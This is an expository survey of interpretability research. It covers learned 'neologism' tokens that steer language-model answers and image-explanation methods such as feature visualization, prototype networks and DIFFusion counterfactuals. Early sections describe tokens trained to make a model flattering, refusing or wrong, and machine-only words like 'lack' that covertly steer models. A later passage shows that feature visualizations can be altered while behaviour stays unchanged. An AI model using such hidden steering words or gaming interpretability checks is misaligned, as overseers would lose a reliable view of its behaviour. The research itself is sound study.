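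1. Freeze the model and add a token. Its embedding starts as a copy of that of an unrelated word, "accurate" or "single".
2. Take an ordinary question, such as "How do I get promoted?", and add "Give me a [new word] answer."
3. Pair it with a chosen answer, which has the desired property, and a rejected answer, which is the kind the model normally gives. If the property is brevity, the chosen answer might be one sentence long.
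4. Adjust only the new embedding, so that the chosen answer becomes more likely compared with the rejected one.

They used 700 questions with three sampled answers each, and tested the tokens on 100 other questions. For an answer y, let r(y) be the logarithm of its probability under the model with the trained token, minus the logarithm of its probability under the original model. The loss, in the form that Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) give in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, is

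loss = −log σ(β · [r(chosen) − r(rejected)]) − log σ(β · r(chosen))

The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes. Park and colleagues used β = 0.2. Before training has any effect, both values of r are 0 and the loss is 1.39. If r rises to 10 for the chosen answer and falls to −5 for the rejected one, the loss drops to 0.18.

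The second term is needed because the first depends only on the difference between the answers. If r were −5 for the chosen answer and −20 for the rejected one, the difference would still be 15, although both answers had become less likely. The second term keeps the loss at 1.36 in that case, so making both answers less likely barely reduces the loss.

Hewitt and colleagues measured success as the share of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training answers that a token closed. For example, Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the one-sentence training answers averaged 1.2, so a token that brought the average down to 2 sentences would close 98% of the gap. The other two columns of results in the table come from replacing the token with the model's own explanation of its meaning.

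| Property of the answers | Token | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

### Asking a model what its new word means

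Hewitt and colleagues call the model's own account of a token a self-verbalization. To get one, they asked Gemma for synonyms or asked it twelve open questions, such as what answers of this kind are like. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies to the open questions into one instruction. For the token trained on wrong answers, one of Gemma's replies included the phrase "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". This is surprising because the training included examples of such answers but no descriptions of them.

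A description can sound right but be wrong, so the researchers also introduced plug-in evaluation. They replaced the token in the prompt with its description and measured how closely the answers changed in the way the token had changed them. On average, the long descriptions closed 83% of the gap, and the first synonyms closed 25%.

Plug-in evaluation shows that a description has the right effect on one measurement, not that it means the same thing as the token. The long description for wrong answers included instructions to give random words or strings of characters. It closed 127% of the gap, or about 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, compared with 7.6 for the training answers. The description was evidently more extreme than what the token had learned.

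The long descriptions may also reflect more than Gemma's own account. Each question asked for a "[new word] answer", so Gemma could reply in the style it was describing. If a reply flattered the reader, for example, Gemini could have used that to work out what the token does, even if the reply's content was nonsense. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like".

Several of the synonyms seem to be left over from the starting word. The token for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The token for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Training moved these embeddings far enough to change the answers, but perhaps not far enough to change the synonyms Gemma listed. Training the same token from several starting words would show which synonyms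 come from training.

### A synonym that only machines use

The idea of plug-in evaluation came from an odd result. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a token trained on one-sentence answers, the list included "lack". They then added "Give me a lack answer." to the end of ordinary questions. Gemma answered a request for a tiramisu recipe with three ingredients and the word "Repeat." Its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to a single sentence.

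The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no part in the training, cutting its median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they affect models consistently in ways people wouldn't expect from their meaning. Another, "unrivaled", made Gemma's answers more flattering.

Not every odd word shortens answers. "Record" was also on a list of synonyms for one-sentence answers, but it closed 0% of the gap. "Lack" therefore seems to have a real link with brevity in these models. People might understand a "lack answer" as one with something missing, but few would guess that it meant a short one.

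A list of words can thus pass a test on models and still mislead a reader, as the evolved description of squirreltail might.

### Using, recognising and combining new words

A token that changes a model's answers may still be useless for recognising the same property in answers from elsewhere. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), which needed tokens for particular kinds of bad behaviour, tested whether a model could use a token to tell answers with the behaviour from answers without it, and to compare two answers consistently. Training only on requests such as "Give me a [new word] answer" failed in 11 of 12 cases. Training on questions, such as "Does this trajectory contain [new word]?" or which of two answers contained more of it, worked for every model and concept tried, although one run fell just short on consistency. Recognition is what matters for an image feature,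 so a token for one would probably need to be trained on questions like these.

New words also don't combine reliably. Using the model Mistral 7B, Park and colleagues trained one token for short answers and another for answers suited to children. Used separately, the tokens closed 95.5% and 69.2% of the gap, respectively. When a prompt contained both, they closed 84.5% and 23.4%. Ordinary instructions closed 94.8% and 85.7%, so the new word was worse than existing ones for answers suited to children, which are easy to ask for in English. When asked what that token meant, the model sometimes produced words that don't exist, such as "poornessily".

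Better training data may help separately trained tokens work together. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) trained each token on exercises that mixed the target skill with many others, and found that the tokens could then be combined. They tested this on digit strings and written text.

Most of these tokens stand for things that English can already express. One exception is a token Hewitt and colleagues trained to mean answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. No everyday word describes this property, and it may be hard to spot by reading. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the token, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples. The token was trained on many more examples, but the result suggests that a model can learn a word for something people would struggle to define. The plug-in results in the table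 above, by contrast, all concern properties that are easy to name.

### Learned words for textures

An experiment on texture would train a token on a visual feature and then ask the model to describe it. The closest attempt is an older paper, *Learning to Decompose Visual Features with Latent Textual Prompts*, in which Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained sequences of embeddings as text input for CLIP without tying each sequence to a class. A further layer combined the resulting scores to classify the image. To interpret the sequences, the researchers looked up the existing words closest to each embedding. These included "red", "ring" and "stripe", and the images that best matched these sequences looked appropriate.

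They also found symbols and meaningless words. They acknowledge that the method isn't rigorous, because the features may go beyond the existing vocabulary. As with CLIP-Dissect's labels, the nearest word may not be a good fit.

Two papers have given vision-language models new words through the prompt rather than as trained tokens. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) asks models to invent and define words for shapes, colours and arrangements that recur in a set of images. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) pairs a new object with a made-up name, then alters the object to study how models apply the name. No study seems to have trained a token for a visual feature and had the model describe it.

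To do this for the butterfly fringe, someone could collect image patches that activate the hindwing-fringe unit, add patches from look-alike wings that don't, and train "flimbed" as a token in a vision-language model. If the model could then sort new patches by whether they were flimbed, the token would match the feature at least roughly.

The token might still not explain the classifier faithfully, because it would represent whatever common feature the vision-language model detected in the patches, which might be a dark background rather than the fringe. Researchers would need to check that the token's matches predicted the unit's activation on new images, especially images with only the fringe or only the dark background.

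The model would also have to describe the token in existing words. If "flimbed" sorted the patches well but the model's best description of it didn't, the difference might measure how much the description left out. Or the model might just be bad at describing itself. In Gemma's case, the token for frequent use of "like" closed 103% of the gap, while its description closed only 32%, even though the concept is easy to state ("use the word 'like' a lot").

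Plug-in evaluation would need people, instead of the model, to read the description without seeing the training patches and then sort new photographs of wings. The example of "lack" shows why a second model can't replace them.

A picture might convey the token's meaning better than a description. Perera and colleagues suggest generating images from a learned token to check whether it represents something irrelevant in its training photographs. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) found that models handling both text and images can use their own image generator to picture concepts in their internal states, such as the elephant behind the answer "Africa". If this also worked for "flimbed", a person could see whether the token stood for the fringe or for the dark background behind it.

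## Explaining a feature by showing images

A picture can show a feature that is hard to describe, such as the fringe on a butterfly's hindwing. But it also contains colours, shapes and a background that may have nothing to do with the feature. Researchers have tried explaining features with synthetic images, photographs, comparisons with training images, and pairs of images that differ as little as possible, and have tested most of these methods on people.

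### Synthetic images in place of labels

Feature visualization produced the synthetic images for the high-low frequency detectors. Starting from random noise, it repeats this step to raise a unit's activation:

x ← x + η · ∇a(x)

where x is the image, a(x) is the unit's activation, ∇a(x) lists how fast the activation rises with each pixel, and η sets the size of the step. If the activation rises at a rate of 3 with one pixel and falls at a rate of 1 with another, and η is 0.01, the first pixel goes up by 0.03 and the second goes down by 0.01.

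Optimizing an image only to activate a unit tends to produce noisy patterns like those in adversarial examples. Researchers therefore shift and rotate the image slightly between steps and add penalties that favour more natural pictures. The resulting images are easier to look at, but they depend on these choices as well as on the unit.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that words lose information, so it uses synthetic images instead of labels. Its "semantic dictionary" pairs each neuron's activation on a photograph with that neuron's synthetic image, and sorts the pairs by activation. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, a reader sees small pictures of features such as floppy ears, snouts and fur instead of a list of numbered neurons.

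A strongly active neuron may have little effect on the class score, so the article also estimates each neuron's effect by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the score rises with that activation. Suppose a fur neuron has an activation of 8 and a rate of 0.1, while an ear neuron has an activation of 5 and a rate of 0.4. The fur neuron comes first in the dictionary, but it adds about 0.8 to the score, compared with 2 for the ear neuron. Ranking neurons by estimated effect comes closer to a faithful explanation, though the estimate assumes the score changes at a constant rate as activation changes. The article also calls its own interfaces speculative.

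In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compared these images to variable names in a computer program. A picture is easier to remember and more informative than "4b:409", the number of a neuron in InceptionV1. The photographs that most strongly activate this neuron show dogs' heads, but it might respond only to the snout, or to a texture of fur found only on the head. The synthetic image contained a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as on a real dog, so Olah concluded that the neuron detects something like a whole head.

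The main argument for synthetic images is that photographs contain many things that occur together, while an image built from noise should contain only what the neuron responds to. Such an image can serve as a variable name if people can use it to distinguish one neuron from another, but to explain the neuron, it must also let them predict how the neuron will respond to other images.

### Comparing synthetic images with photographs

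*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could predict which images would strongly activate a given channel of InceptionV1. In the main version, participants saw nine images that strongly activated the channel and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. Some participants saw only one strongly activating image.

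| Example images | Participants in the experiment | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One strong | 23 | 64% | 73% |

People who saw no examples performed close to chance. Synthetic images helped, but photographs helped more. People were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs in the first experiment. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference, and it mattered little whether the researchers picked channels at random or chose ones whose synthetic images looked especially clear. Photographs were more helpful in most layers, including early ones that respond to colours and textures.

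Photographs had an advantage in this test because the images people had to judge were also photographs. But most classifiers work on photographs, so people usually need to make this kind of prediction.

Synthetic images might still be better at separating features that occur together. To test this, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a plain square 90 pixels wide. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. People had to choose the copy that would still activate the unit strongly.

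Online participants were right 67% of the time with synthetic images and 66% to 67% of the time with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Without examples, they were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they guessed that the unit responded to the main object. The examples added only about seven percentage points, and synthetic images were no better than the others at isolating the cause of a unit's response. The result for blurred photographs suggests that image patches would not help much more, because cropping out the surroundings is similar to blurring them.

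A synthetic image may also activate a unit in a different way from a photograph. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) generated an image for each class score in InceptionV1 and compared the activations it caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs of the class. On their scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The synthetic images scored about 0 in the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, a synthetic cat was therefore no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of an airplane was. The similarity rose in later layers.

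The same researchers showed that someone with access to a network can change its synthetic images while leaving its behaviour on photographs almost unchanged. They also proved that knowing which images activate a unit most and least isn't enough to tell whether its activation on a third image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum, unless people already know a lot about the unit. For example, two units might both reach their maximum of 10 on the same picture of fine stripes, but on slightly coarser stripes one might have an activation of 8 and the other an activation of 1. The picture alone doesn't show how fine the stripes must be to activate either unit strongly.

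The proof rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that synthetic images are useless for typical units. People in Borowski and colleagues' experiments did much better than chance with them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images alongside photographs and other methods to form hypotheses, but not using synthetic images to confirm those hypotheses.

### Photographs at the top of the range

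Researchers usually choose photographs as MILAN does, by taking the few that activate a unit most and marking or cropping the region where the unit is most active. Like synthetic images, these photographs have the weakness of coming from the extreme end of the unit's activation range.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the choice between two photographs for nine models, with about 84 units from each and more than 1,900 participants. For every model, people were right about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs, and less often when they were synthetic images. Neither larger models nor more training data made units easier to understand. People did at least as well with GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest model, as with the newest.

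The researchers then made the test harder for two of the models by asking people about photographs at the 99th percentile of activation instead of the most extreme ones. The examples stayed the same. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic. People had evidently learned to recognise the most extreme cases, but not the unit's ordinary responses. This is a serious problem for textures that differ in amount, since a row of very fine fringes doesn't show how fine a fringe has to be to activate the unit.

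Even the 80% figure overstates what people learned from the examples. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range, which give almost no information about what it detects. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but people were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could still rule out the photograph that looked more like the weakly activating examples. If the weakly activating examples all show corn, a new photograph of corn is probably the wrong answer.

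This shortcut also changed the ranking of the two networks. In the nine-model study, the ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer was further above what people could score with uninformative examples.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues therefore replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in six vision transformers, and chose features that mattered for classifying particular images. Participants saw one synthetic image of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heat maps showing which parts activated it. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph, while others described the feature in their own words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

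The score for a click depends on the share p of the photograph's pixels that respond less strongly than the chosen one, and on the corresponding share m for a pixel with average activation:

- if p is below m, the score is 0.5 · p/m;
- otherwise, it is 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m).

Suppose 70% of the pixels are below average. A click on a pixel stronger than 94% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.3 = 0.9, and a click on one stronger than only 35% scores 0.25. The researchers treat 0.5 as the chance level, but random clicks would average 0.4 in this example. Scores are therefore only roughly comparable between features.

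The table gives the typical score for clicks (multiplied by 100), the similarity between different people's descriptions of a feature, and people's confidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Clicks | Similarity of descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on class labels | 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, a smaller version | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
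| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.43 | 3.68 |

People could usually find roughly the right place, so images convey something about these features. But a correct click, like a saliency map, gives only a location. Some clicks may also have been right because people chose the most prominent object. The descriptions test understanding more directly, although a similarity of 0.5 is hard to interpret on its own.

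People felt most sure about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating them and agreed least on how to describe them. Anyone who judges image explanations by whether they seem clear could therefore choose the wrong ones.

People could locate and describe features more easily in models whose features responded to small, well-defined regions. This could make surface textures harder to explain than object parts, since a texture often covers most of an object. People also did better with models that group broad categories of things as people do. Whether a model agreed with people on fine differences, such as those between two butterfly species, had no clear effect. These patterns come from only six models, so they are suggestive at best.

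### Concepts defined by example images

Example images can also define a feature that someone wants to look for. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* introduced the concept activation vector for this purpose. The method needs no name for the concept, only pictures of it:

1. Collect images that have the feature, such as patches of a particular wing fringe, and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the classifier and record the activations in one layer.
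3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector v, which has length 1, is at right angles to the boundary and points towards the examples.
4. For each image x of a class, calculate the sensitivity

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations in that layer, and h is the class score as a function of those activations. A positive S(x) means adding a little more of the concept would raise the score. Suppose the layer has two activations, v is (0.6, 0.8), and the class score changes at rates of 2 and −1 as each activation increases. The sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. For another image with rates of 1 and −2, the sensitivity is −1.0. The overall result for a class is the share of its images with a positive sensitivity.

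FaithTrace uses almost the same formula, but takes its direction from a phrase instead of a set of pictures. Pictures work better for a texture without a name. But both the sensitivity and FaithTrace's influence score measure only the effect of adding more of a feature.

Like a learned token, the vector may also stand for something else that the examples share, such as a dark background. Adding dark images without a fringe to the random set would show whether the background affects the result. Any two sets of images will produce a vector, so researchers compare the result with those from vectors for random sets.

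The paper tested saliency maps on people but did not test whether people could understand concept vectors. The calculation can provide evidence about the classifier, but a reader who learns that a class score is sensitive to "what these 30 patches share" still has to work out what the patches have in common.

### Prototype networks

Prototype networks make comparisons with example patches part of the classification. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Xiao, Ding and Liu (2022) describe in *Learnable Visual Words for Interpretable Image Recognition*. It adds a layer of prototypes to a convolutional network. Each prototype p is a vector that the network compares with the activation vector z of every patch in an image. The similarity score is

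s = max over z of log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)]

where ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance between the two vectors and ε is a very small number that prevents division by zero. With natural logarithms, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.1 gives about 2.4. Only the best-matching patch counts. The score for each class is a weighted sum of the similarities to all the prototypes.

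During training, one penalty pulls patches of an image towards prototypes of its own class, and another pushes them away from prototypes of other classes. The method periodically replaces each prototype with the closest vector from a training patch, so that it can show the prototype as a piece of a photograph. A model for 200 bird species has ten prototypes per species. To explain a prediction, it can show ten pairs of patches, each matching a part of the bird to a similar part of a bird in the training photographs.

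This explanation is faithful in one important sense, because ProtoPNet calculates the class from these similarities. But it applies only to ProtoPNet, not to an ordinary classifier already in use. The design can also reduce accuracy. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on uncropped photographs, an ordinary ResNet-34 identified the correct flower in 98.2% of flower photographs and the correct breed in 79.0% of dog photographs, while ProtoPNet built on the same network did so in 86.3% and 69.3%.

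The comparison is also between activation vectors, but the reader sees only patches of photographs. Two wing patches may look alike to a person because both are orange, but have nearly identical vectors because of a fine pattern the person hasn't noticed. The reader sees that the patches match but doesn't learn which shared property made their vectors similar.

### Do the matches convince people?

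*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested such explanations on nearly 1,000 people. It compared ProtoPNet with ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and with two methods that produce heat maps. To stop people from relying on what they already knew, the researchers tested all the methods on bird species and hid the species' names. They also simplified the prototype explanations, because people in pilot studies found the originals overwhelming.

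In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four possible predictions, each with an explanation, and had to pick the right one. They did so only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations seem to have made predictions more believable without giving people a reliable way to check them. These figures cover visual explanations in general, not just prototypes.

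Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the part of the photograph the network had matched with it. Their ratings differed from the network's similarity scores, so some patches with high scores didn't look similar to people. This matters especially for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, because their explanations depend on the reader seeing the resemblance.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) accepts that mismatches occur but criticises HIVE's design. People may use its fine-grained rating scale in different ways, and the study tested only two prototype methods, on a single set of images. HIVE also showed each prototype inside a rectangle, which could include parts of the bird even when the network had responded only to the background. Some of the mismatches may therefore have come from how HIVE displayed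 the patches. Davoodi and colleagues instead outline the strongest part of the heat map.

They propose that a prototype should be recognisable and look like the region it matches, and that people should be able to follow how the network reaches a decision from its prototypes. To test recognisability, they show people two marked patches and ask which one better identifies the subject of the photograph. This test counts a patch of background as a bad prototype, although a patch of water would be a faithful explanation if the network used the sea to identify gulls.

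None of these tests measures whether people learned the feature. A better test for texture would be to show people several matched pairs and then have them predict how strongly new patches would match the same prototype, including patches with the right colour but the wrong texture.

### Changing an image until its class changes

Photographs of two butterfly species usually also differ in pose, lighting and background. A counterfactual image removes most of these differences by changing a photograph as little as possible until it belongs to the other class. A person can switch between the two versions and see what has changed, without having to remember a texture from one picture to the next.

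Many methods make these changes by following the gradient of a classifier's score. This ties the result to a particular classifier, but adversarial examples are made in a similar way, so the method can produce changes that people can't see. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an image generator and the average difference between two sets of photographs, with no classifier and no description in words.

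The generator is a diffusion model that takes a CLIP embedding of an image as its guide, in place of a text prompt. Each step is

x_{t−1} = μ(x_t, c) + σ_t · z_t

Here x_t is the noisy image at step t, c is the CLIP embedding, μ is the network's estimate of the next, less noisy image, and z_t is random noise scaled by σ_t. DIFFusion edits a photograph in three stages.

**Noise inversion.** The method first adds different amounts of noise to the photograph to get a noisy version for every step. It then works out which z_t would lead the generator from each version to the next:

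z_t = (x_{t−1} − μ(x_t, c)) / σ_t

Suppose the network's estimate for one pixel is 0.50, the pixel's actual value in the next version is 0.70, and σ_t is 0.1. Then z_t is 2. Running the generator with this stored value gives 0.50 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.70 again. The stored noise therefore preserves the details of this photograph.

**Shifting the embedding.** The method averages the CLIP embeddings of each class, subtracts one average from the other, and adds the difference to the photograph's embedding:

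ĉ = c + ω · (average of target class − average of original class)

The number ω sets the strength of the change. If the averages were (0.8, 0.5) for monarch butterflies and (0.6, 0.7) for viceroys, the difference would be (−0.2, 0.2). A monarch photograph at (0.96, 0.28) would move to (0.76, 0.48) with ω = 1.

To make the new image, the generator runs again with the stored noise and the new embedding. If the new embedding raises the estimate for the pixel above from 0.50 to 0.55, the pixel ends up at 0.75 instead of 0.70. Starting the generator at a later, less noisy step keeps the result closer to the original image.

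For each photograph, the researchers made ten versions with increasingly strong changes and kept the first one that changed the answer given by a group of three classifiers. They found such a version for every monarch and viceroy they tested, and for every simulated black hole image. For the butterflies and retinal scans, they first adapted the generator to the new kind of image. About 50 photographs per class were usually enough for the averages.

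### Three minutes of study

Chiquier and colleagues then tested whether the images could teach people to tell the classes apart, using three groups of ten participants. The first group studied ordinary, unpaired images of both classes. The second watched videos of original images changing into counterfactuals made by the best competing method, and the third watched the same kind of video made with DIFFusion. Everyone studied for three minutes and then labelled 50 images, half from each class. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation in brackets.

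| Study material | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired images | 78.6% (13.7) | 61.6% (22.8) |
| Competing counterfactuals | 77.2% (11.5) | 62.8% (16.8) |
| DIFFusion | 90.8% (4.8) | 87.8% (10.4) |

DIFFusion's advantage over unpaired images was 12 percentage points for black holes and 26 for butterflies. The groups were small, so the estimates are imprecise. The reported averages and deviations imply 95% confidence intervals of about 2 to 22 points and 9 to 43 points. But the advantage appeared in both tests, and scores varied much less with DIFFusion. The results for the competing method suggest that the edit has to bring out the right differences as well as show a transition.

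The study didn't compare the video with a written description. A sentence saying that viceroys have a dark line across the hindwing and monarchs don't might have taught people as much. In the chick sexing study, people improved greatly after only a minute with words and sketches. The black hole result is better evidence that images can convey something people have no words for, because experts had no established list of visible differences between images from the two kinds of simulation, MAD and SANE. The butterfly and black hole study tested people straight after the lesson, so it doesn't show how long the skill lasts.

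The edited images also helped the researchers put the differences into words. They noticed that SANE images have more uniform wisps and a less prominent bright ring around the black hole. The project page for *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* describes the marks along the edge of a viceroy butterfly's wing as more "scaley" or "gothic". These words would mean little to someone who hadn't seen the wings, but alongside the two images they direct attention to a particular difference.

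### A difference between classes, or a classifier's reason

DIFFusion shows how two sets of photographs differ on average. A classifier may use only some of those differences, or it may use others that the edited photographs don't show. When Chiquier and colleagues edited photographs of squirreltail to look like another grass, Canada wild rye, the background changed more than the plant did, which fits the desert plants on the evolved word list for squirreltail. When they edited dachshunds to look like corgis, the dogs changed more than the jungle or desert behind them, although the background also differed between the two sets. The researchers consider this sensitivity to the dataset both a limitation and a way to reveal the dataset's biases.

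An edit can change several things in an image at once, so a different answer from the classifier doesn't show which change was responsible. The edit from monarch to viceroy adds a line across the wing, makes the head smaller and alters the marks along the wing's edge. A classifier might use only the line, and a person watching the video couldn't tell. To find out, researchers could make each change separately and see which ones alter the class score. If altering only the marks along the edge changed the score, that would be good evidence that the classifier uses those marks, whether or not "scaley" is the right word for them.

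## Combining words with image patches

Words and image patches are worth combining because each supplies information the other lacks. A patch shows an exact texture, but it also has a colour, a shape and a brightness, and nothing in it shows which of these matters to the classifier. A word such as "texture" identifies the kind of property that matters, but not its exact value.

### The tailor's swatch

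In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman discussed swatches, the small pieces of cloth that tailors show customers. A swatch is a sample of the cloth's colour, weave and pattern, but not of its size or shape, although it has those too. Goodman called this exemplification. A sample exemplifies a property if it has the property and also refers to it. In *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), he imagined a customer who orders upholstery fabric exactly like the sample and receives hundreds of small pieces with zigzag edges.

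Real customers rarely have this problem, because they and their tailors share a convention about what swatches are for. No such convention exists for a patch cut from a photograph to explain a classifier, so a caption has to take its place. In McDowell's phrase "that shade", the word "shade" likewise specifies the kind of property, and the paint chip supplies the value.

Suppose a unit responds to fine scales on a butterfly's wing, whatever their colour. A reader sees an example patch with an orange wing, fine scales and a dark background, and has to sort eight new patches by whether they have the feature. The new patches cover every combination of orange or red wings, fine or coarse scales, and dark or pale backgrounds, so four of them have it.

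| Explanation | How the reader sorts the patches | Correct on average |
|---|---|---|
| Patch alone | Guesses whether colour, texture or background matters | 5.3 of 8 |
| "Texture" alone | Separates fine from coarse, but guesses which kind activates the unit | 4 of 8 |
| Both | Picks the patches with fine scales | 8 of 8 |

With the patch alone, the reader gets all eight right if they guess texture, but only four if they guess colour or background. With the word alone, the reader can sort the patches into the right two groups but has to guess which group is which, so on average they do no better than tossing a coin for each patch.

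Real patches are harder to sort because "texture" covers fineness, regularity and direction, among other things. A caption that said "fineness" would be more specific. More patches can also help. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proposes a prototype network that shows several training patches for each prototype, because a single patch often leaves it unclear whether the network is comparing colour or shape. A red wing with fine scales on a pale background, placed beside the orange one, would rule out colour and background without any words. This works only if the training images include such a patch. If every finely scaled wing is orange, more examples won't separate fineness from colour.

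### Finding out which property matters

Someone who captions a patch just by looking at it may name the wrong property. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) instead base the caption on how the network responds when a property changes. They trained ProtoPNet, the prototype network described earlier, on photographs of 200 bird species, then altered the photographs in five ways.

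| Property | Alteration |
|---|---|
| Contrast | Blend the photograph with its average grey |
| Saturation | Blend the photograph with its greyscale version |
| Hue | Shift the hue of every pixel |
| Shape | Warp the photograph by moving pixels along a sine wave in both directions |
| Texture | Remove fine detail with a denoising filter that keeps the overall shape |

The importance of a property for one photograph is g − ĝ, where g is the network's similarity score between the prototype and the best-matching patch, and ĝ is the score for the same patch after the alteration. For the prototype as a whole, the researchers average over all the training photographs, giving more weight to those that match it well:

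importance = Σ g · (g − ĝ) / Σ g

Suppose a prototype shows a yellow breast. Changing the hue of a photograph of a yellow bird lowers its score from 4 to 3, while a photograph of a grey bird scores 1 with or without the change. The grey bird doesn't have the feature, so it shows little about what the prototype represents. Weighting each drop by the photograph's original score gives an average of (4 × 1 + 1 × 0)/5 = 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a plain average.

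One prototype showed a bird's red, webbed feet. According to its scores, hue mattered most and shape hardly at all. When the researchers checked the photographs of other species that matched it best, they found red feet rather than webbed ones. Another patch seemed to show a red eye, but hue had little importance, and its best matches included birds with black eyes. These matches shared a pattern of dark and light stripes around the eye. Captions based only on how the patches looked might have named webbed feet and a red eye, which would probably have misled the reader.

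The scores can also distinguish patches that look alike. Four prototypes for the white pelican looked very similar, but hue mattered most for two, texture for the third, and shape and contrast for the fourth.

The check against other photographs is good evidence for these examples, but the general evidence is weaker. Nauta and colleagues compared the scores from training photographs with those from test photographs and reported tiny p-values as proof that the two did not differ. In the test they used, a tiny p-value normally indicates that they do differ. They also acknowledge that the denoising filter may slightly affect shape, a problem shared by the experiments on how much classifiers rely on texture.

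The researchers tuned the five alterations so that each moved the network's internal representation equally far on average. This makes the scores easier to compare, but it means they altered a property more strongly when the network was less sensitive to it. The scores are therefore better for comparing prototypes than for judging whether the network as a whole relies more on hue or on texture. The researchers didn't test whether the captions helped people predict the network's similarity scores. The method should also work for a unit in an ordinary classifier, with the unit's activation in place of the similarity score.

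### Written reasons with marked regions

Earlier systems combined text and images to explain whole decisions. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced two datasets for training and testing one such system. For the first, people looked at 18,030 photographs of 397 activities and completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because", without naming the activity. The second has about 42,000 written reasons for answers to questions about photographs, such as "Is this a healthy meal?" For a sample of photographs in each dataset, people also marked the regions that best justified the answer.

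The model first chooses an answer. It then combines this answer with the question and the image, and calculates a value a for each cell of a 14-by-14 grid over the photograph. These values become weights that add up to 1:

α_i = exp(a_i) / Σ_j exp(a_j)

If a grid had only three cells, with values of 2, 0 and 0, the first cell would get 79% of the weight. A language network receives the weighted sum of the cells' features and writes the reason one word at a time. The weights also serve as a heat map. The model wasn't trained on the marked regions, so it learned which cells to weight heavily only from what helped it reproduce people's written reasons.

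The heat map shows what the model used to write the sentence. The model uses a different map to choose the answer, and the two can differ a lot. For activities, the correlation with the regions people marked was 0.39 for the sentence map and 0.01 for the answer map. The explanation seems to highlight what a person would have marked, even when the model based its answer on something else.

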